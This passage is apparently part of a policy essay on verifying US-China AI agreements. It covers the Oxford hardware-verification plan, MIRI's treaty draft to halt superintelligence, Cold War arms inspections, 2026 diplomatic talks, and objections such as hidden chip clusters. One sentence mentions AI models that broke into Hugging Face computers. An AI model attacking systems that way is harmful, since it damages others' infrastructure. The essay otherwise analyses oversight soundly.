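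China also has part of the regulatory system that inspections would need. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes China's mandatory registration and testing of models as part of the world's most extensive AI regulations. But registering a model doesn't give inspectors access to the site where a company trained it, so China would also have to build an inspectorate.

A government can prepare for an agreement even if it wants to win the race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government-run American project to build human-level AI include a team working on verification technology. The United States could then still choose a deal if the project turned out to be too dangerous to finish.

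### Verification without opening the files

Harack and colleagues give the most detailed technical plan, in a report for an Oxford University research program. They assume that states will demand secrecy. They also assume that developers will be able to spread training over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may soon get much more out of the same chips. Inspectors therefore can't inspect only the largest sites.

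The plan has two parts. States would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centers, and they would set up a separate data center that both sides had verified, where computers could check confidential material. A check on a Chinese developer might run like this:

1. Devices in the developer's data center keep a sealed record of the traffic between its chips.
2. The developer declares what each job was.
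3. American inspectors pick a short stretch of one job at random.
4. The developer sends the code and data for that stretch, in encrypted form, to the jointly verified center.
5. Computers there repeat the work, compare the result with the sealed record, and test whether the job obeyed the rule.
6. The center releases a pass or a fail and erases everything else.

The devices do so little that engineers from both countries can take one apart and check that it has no hidden functions. They could hardly do that with a modern AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors. The joint center is harder because each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the computers and that no information except the answer leaked out.

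Harack and colleagues think this could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They rate several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates possible misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
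| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons do badly because they move around and because no army wants a rival to examine how they work.

The few years start only when somebody pays for the work, and so far the projects are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes a pilot that records traffic and repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds such hardware, so it has an interest in the idea. A testbed at the startup Lucid Computing is probably more useful. A government-funded team there tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

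### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the institute, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

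The treaty would ban training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of the cap in the earlier example of developers A and B. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. At the speeds assumed earlier, A's 100,000 chips could reach the 10^24 threshold in about seven hours.

Under the draft, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. That many chips would take about five years to reach the upper threshold, but only 18 days to reach the lower one. They would also be enough for a good deal of research on algorithms, so the draft bans research that advances frontier AI or makes verification harder. The ban relies on few people being able to do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so that inspectors could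 interview them and intelligence agencies could watch them.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the coalition, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to monitored sites until tamper-resistant chip features made some visits unnecessary. The United States and China could also each gather their own evidence.

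A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, other members could use whatever means they had to disrupt its work. These threats are credible against a small country but much less so against the two leaders, the United States and China, because the council has no neutral member to judge between them and both have nuclear weapons. In practice, the main penalty for a breach by either would be that the other resumed racing.

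Both designs start from chips, which are easier to track than data or ideas, but they ask governments to give up different things.

| | Oxford report | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find out which AI agreements states could verify | Stop progress towards superintelligence |
| Main evidence | Special hardware and confidential checks | Monitored chips, inspectors, interviews and intelligence |
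| What a state gives up | Sole control over the equipment in its data centers | Large training runs, some research, and privacy at monitored sites |
| Main assumption | Engineers can protect secrets well enough | Governments fear superintelligence more than inspection |
| When it could start | After a few years' work | As soon as governments agree |

In 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but they admitted that the political will didn't exist. The Oxford plan would be easier for a general to accept, but it can't start yet. Governments could combine the two by starting with on-site inspectors and replacing some of them with devices as the devices prove reliable. This order seems the most sensible because inspectors could also report how people try to cheat.

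### What American and Soviet inspectors did

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Each country could post up to 30 monitors around the clock at one of the other's missile plants. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow, and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate. They could examine anything leaving the factory that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but they couldn't wander around inside.

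By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, but the ban continued. The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. By then inspectors no longer had the right to investigate, which is a good reason for AI inspections to last as long as the limits they check.

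In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test on the other's territory to help resolve a disagreement about verification. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither side had ratified it, and the Americans doubted that distant seismic stations could measure Soviet tests accurately. They preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet scientists took their instruments to an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists took theirs to one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The governments then agreed on verification rules, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. The rules were only briefly in use, because the Soviet Union had already conducted its last test and the United States conducted its last in 1992.

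*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this experiment with helping to advance arms control. A similar experiment with AI would take few resources. American and Chinese engineers could each run an old training job on a small cluster while the other side tried to measure it, then swap roles. Neither side would have to reveal anything about its latest models, and they would find out which measurements both could accept.

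New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors at a missile base chose a missile, and the hosts showed them its warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty the following year, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

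A quota of 18 inspections a year would be fairly good for catching widespread lying about data centers, but poor for catching a single lie. Suppose the United States certifies 100 sites and Chinese inspectors recheck 18 of them at random. If five of the certificates are false, the inspectors have a 64% chance of picking at least one of them, but the chance falls to 18% if only one is false. The same quota would cover a larger share of the sites in a country that has fewer of them. If China had 30 sites, American inspectors could visit 60% of them in a year.

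### How computing differs from missiles

AI models are harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors can watch for missiles at a factory's gates, but a model with a trillion parameters can fit on a drive small enough for a coat pocket. The same chips can also train a forbidden model and answer customers' questions on the same day, while a missile has no peaceful use that inspectors could mistake for a military one. A developer that deletes a model may have another copy, so deletion doesn't ensure that the model is gone, as destroying a missile does.

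Inspectors can count covered warheads without learning how to build one. Secrets are harder to protect in AI inspections, because an inspector deciding whether a training run used a forbidden method generally has to look at the method. The Oxford plan's joint data center is an attempt to give code similar protection.

Monitors could count finished AI chips as they leave the factory, much as inspectors monitored what left the Votkinsk missile plant. But most of the best chips come from Taiwan, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would also need Taiwan's cooperation, and the two governments dispute Taiwan's status.

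### Where the United States and China stand

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

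Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments issued statements afterward. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses its own term for AI. In them, the governments announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session due by the end of November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

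The channel could be valuable if a model like the ones that broke into Hugging Face attacked computers in the other country. But a week before the leaders met again, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing it in general terms. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release. That would give their inspectors some common terms, but it wouldn't let them inspect sites in the other country.

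At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi said the countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told the summit that he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Xinhua's account mentions human control but no military agreement. Neither account mentions another session of the dialogue.

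The military promise is the most specific result of these talks, and it belongs to the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. None of the announcements mentions inspection or a limit on development. The leaders have another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

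### The case against, and the replies

*Hidden clusters.* A state can hide chips in a military base, and it has far more money and legal power to do so than a company. AI Frontiers proposes looking for them through chip makers' sales records, which works better for Nvidia's chips than for China's own. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply, so American inspectors would increasingly depend on records kept in China. But states can also use satellites and spies to find hidden chips, which companies can't.

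A hidden cluster matters more when the limit on operations per run is lower. A thousand hidden chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 29 days, but a run of 5 × 10^25 would take them about four years. A strict treaty like MIRI's therefore needs a much more thorough search than a looser cap does.

Chinese inspectors with access to Anthropic's code would be well placed to copy it. AI Frontiers argues that inspection would change little, because states can already steal these secrets by hacking companies or bribing their staff. That is plausible for some secrets, but as a general rule it understates the risk, because inspectors can ask for explanations of what they see, which a thief usually can't do. The country that is ahead in AI also has more to lose. A better response is to start with the least intrusive checks, as chemical weapons inspectors do, and to inspect code only in the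 jointly verified data center.

American employees can talk to reporters, sue their employers and testify to Congress. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret project might go to prison. Under identical rules, China would therefore learn more about the United States than the United States would learn about China. A treaty clause protecting whistleblowers wouldn't fix this, because the engineer would have to trust the same government that was hiding the project. American negotiators should put less weight on interviews and more on physical evidence.

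China also distrusts the United States. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators think Washington proposed AI talks because it fears China is gaining the upper hand, and that they expect it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. The Commerce Department did further restrict China's access to chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Beijing has good reason to refuse a count of its chips if the count might help Washington decide what to restrict next. The United States may have to promise not to use inspection data for export controls.

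Either country could expel the inspectors, as Russia in effect did under New START. AI Frontiers suggests that the other could then slow that country's AI development by cutting off supplies, sabotaging chip makers or secretly corrupting training runs. Cutting off supplies is a reasonable threat, but corrupting training runs is a terrible one because it could produce the kind of uncontrollable model that the agreement was meant to prevent.

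Bessent argues that American developers must stay ahead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. By contrast, mtslive asks in *America First* whether the United States could slow down alone because only one country can produce a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China halted together, developers in other countries could still catch up, probably within a couple of years, unless the two enforced the halt worldwide.

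The leader can keep its lead in a mutual slowdown. If China is six months behind and both countries go at half speed, China will need a year to reach the current American level. Under a fixed cap, China can keep advancing until it reaches the cap and catches up. The United States should therefore prefer a limit on speed, and China should prefer a cap, but inspectors can check a cap far more easily.
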